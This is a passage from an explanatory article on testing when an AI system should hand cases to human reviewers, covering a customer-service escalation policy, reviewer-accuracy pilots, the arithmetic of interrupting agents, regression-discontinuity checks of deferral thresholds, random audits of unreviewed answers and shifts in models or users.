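Written policies offer another definition. In the two-part customer-service check from *SCOPE*, a hand-off counts as warranted if the customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times. A message that adds a new constraint, a new question or information that changes the situation doesn't count towards the three. The 286 test conversations cover all four combinations about equally:

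| | Handed off | Not handed off |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted | 74 | 69 |
| Not warranted | 70 | 73 |

The agent acted correctly in 147 of these, so a checker that always approved would score 51%. The small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 56% when it applied the whole policy at once and 82% when a program split the policy into narrower questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69% and 95%. The two-part check also separates missed hand-offs from unnecessary ones, which a single accuracy figure would combine. A missed hand-off usually does more harm, so the two errors should be weighted differently.

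People can still disagree about when a hand-off is warranted, even with a precise rule. A language model wrote extra conversations to expose mistakes in an early version of the program. In one, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. She then says that the tracking page lists it as delivered and signed for, but she still wants a refund. Finally, she says that nobody at her address has it and asks again. According to the conversation's label, her second message changed the situation from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery, so that request doesn't count and no hand-off was warranted. The program counted three requests and concluded that a hand-off was warranted. The label follows the written rule, but many managers would want a person to step in at that point, and some would want one much sooner.

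A high score on this test therefore shows only that a checker can apply one company's rule. Testing whether the rule picks out the customers who benefit from a person's help requires data on outcomes, such as whether the problem was solved and whether the customer had to come back.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

READY represents reviewers by a constant. A language model simulating a reviewer would be more detailed, but not necessarily more realistic. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that simulated people probably show less bias, fatigue, emotion and variety than real people. These traits make a reviewer's accuracy hard to predict.

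They propose that developers first test the AI alone, then use simulated people to compare designs quickly, and finally bring in real participants for systems close to deployment. For a hand-off rule, simulation can catch practical faults, such as a message that leaves out the customer's account number. It can also test whether the queue overflows on a busy day, provided the assumed review times are realistic, but it can't supply $q$.

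A pilot to measure $q$ can be small. Suppose real reviewers handle 100 cases picked out by the rule and get 85 right, according to a panel that didn't see their answers. The 95% lower bound on their accuracy is about 78%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using such a bound instead of an estimate. With this bound, the Sonnet threshold in the first table would be safe, but the GPT-5.4 threshold would not, because it requires reviewers to be right at least 80.5% of the time.

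The pilot should give reviewers cases that the rule hands off, in the order and at the pace they would normally receive them. Reviewers should also see whatever they would see in practice, including any draft from the model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring mental effort and whether people rely on the AI to an appropriate degree, as well as accuracy and time. A rule that seems efficient over one afternoon may not stay efficient if it exhausts the reviewers.

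The pilot should also compare the combined system with the model alone and with people alone. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. That average covers many kinds of collaboration, so it is weak evidence about any particular hand-off rule, but it is a good reason not to assume an improvement.

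### What old logs can't show

Researchers can use old records to test a hand-off rule that acts once the answer is complete, since changing the threshold doesn't change what the model wrote. READY tries many thresholds on the same saved runs this way. This doesn't work for a rule that interrupts an agent, because old records don't show what would have happened after the interruption.

Predicting failure well doesn't guarantee that stepping in will help, as *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found. Let $p_f$ be the chance that a run would fail if left alone. Suppose stepping in rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share $d$ of those that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is then $p_f r-(1-p_f)d$, so stepping in helps only if

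$$p_f>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

If $r$ is 30% and $d$ is 10%, the agent has to fail more than 25% of the time for interruptions to help. Interrupting an agent that fails in 15% of its runs would lower its success rate from 85% to 81%.

The interruptions in these experiments came from a language model critic, and the results depended less on how accurately it predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to being corrected. The same problem applies when a person gives advice and returns control to the agent, but not when the person finishes the task. The paper recommends estimating $r$ and $d$ in a small pilot before using any intervention, and its own pilot correctly predicted where intervening would help. But small pilots detect only large effects. In a pilot of 50 runs where 40 would have succeeded without intervention, a disruption rate of 10% amounts to only four runs.

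A rule already in use can also be tested from its records. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) does this with regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. Suppose a system hands off every case with a confidence below 0.85. Cases at 0.84 and 0.86 should be nearly alike, except that a person handles the first group, so a jump in final accuracy between them estimates the effect of the hand-off.

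This also tests the threshold. At the best threshold, a review should raise accuracy by $R/C$, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the gain should be 10 percentage points. If accuracy rises only from 88% to 95%, reviews near the threshold cost more than they save, so the threshold should be lower.

The comparison applies only to cases near the threshold, and it fails if something else changes at the same point, such as a second check that starts at 0.85. It also requires grades for the answers that no reviewer saw.

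### Random audits of unreviewed answers

Once a rule is in use, reviewers see only the cases it hands off (the selective-labels problem), so they can report how often a hand-off was unnecessary but not which other cases should have been handed off. The simplest remedy is to have someone grade a random sample of the answers that went out without review.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases in a month. It hands off 2,000, and reviewers find that the model's own answer was wrong in 500 of those. Estimating how many errors the rule missed requires an audit, so an auditor checks 400 of the other 8,000 answers, chosen at random, and finds 12 errors. At that 3% rate, about 240 of the 8,000 answers were wrong. The exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the number is below 390. The rule therefore caught 500 of about 740 errors, or about 68%, while deferring 20% of cases. Deferring the same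 number of cases at random would have caught about 20% of the errors.

Audits can also detect a decline in accuracy. Suppose a team marks 50 unreviewed answers a week, and 2% of these are normally wrong. Over four weeks, it expects 4 errors in 200 answers. If it investigates whenever it finds 9 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of four-week periods. If the error rate rises to 6%, the team has about an 85% chance of noticing within four weeks. A rise from 2% to 3% would take far more audits to detect.

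The marking has to be very accurate when errors are rare. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the auditor also rejects 2% of the right ones, about half of the answers they reject will be right. A second person should check every answer that the auditor rejects. The auditor shouldn't see the model's confidence, because they might check confident answers less carefully.

Audited cases could go into the reviewers' normal queue without a label. Reviewers would then see some ordinary cases among the hard ones, which might stop them from assuming that the model is always wrong. Each audit also takes reviewers' time away from the cases that the rule handed off, so the cost calculation should include audits.

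### Rare but severe errors

Random audits are bad at catching errors that happen once in a thousand cases. A sample of 375, the size of READY's held-out half, would contain none 69% of the time. READY lets teams add a limit on conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. For the worst 1%, that average would rest on about four of the 375 cases. Chatrath and colleagues advise reporting such a result as insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit. Their clinical results don't include conditional value at risk.

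A team can learn more from the same number of audits by sampling dangerous types of case more heavily. It might audit 10% of the answers that mention a drug dose and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it would then count each error found in the first group as 10 and each error found in the second as 100. This only helps if the team can predict where severe errors are likely.

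Another option is to write test cases. A hospital could write 200 requests modelled on past dosing accidents and count how many of the model's wrong answers the rule hands off. This tests whether the rule catches a known kind of mistake, but it doesn't measure how often that mistake happens in practice, and it can't cover accidents nobody has thought of. For the most serious actions, a fixed trigger that always requires a person is easier to verify than a claim that the signal misses only one error in ten thousand.

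### When the model or the users change

Replacing a model can change when it hands off, even within one family. *Act or Escalate?* found an implicit threshold of 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, but the smaller of the two GPT-5 models had the higher threshold. If a team lets the model decide when to escalate, an upgrade could immediately leave its reviewers overwhelmed or idle.

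How much of the test a team has to repeat depends on what has changed. Under READY, a new reliability target, review cost or estimate of reviewer accuracy requires only a new calculation. A new definition of a right answer requires marking the saved runs again, if they contain enough detail. A new model, prompt, tool or group of users requires running the cases again. If the team then picks a new threshold, it also needs held-out cases that it hasn't used to judge an earlier threshold.

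Changes among users are harder to notice than changes to the model because no version number marks them. Suppose an assistant's unreviewed answers are wrong 1% of the time on refunds and 15% of the time on customs rules. If customs questions make up 10% of those answers and refunds the rest, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If a new trade rule pushes the customs share to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 6.6%, even though the error rate on each subject hasn't changed.

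A team that tracks subjects separately can predict this rise from the new mix without marking any more answers. But the prediction assumes that customs questions have not become harder. If the new rule also makes the model's knowledge outdated, the 15% is wrong too, and the team will need new audits of customs answers to find out by how much.
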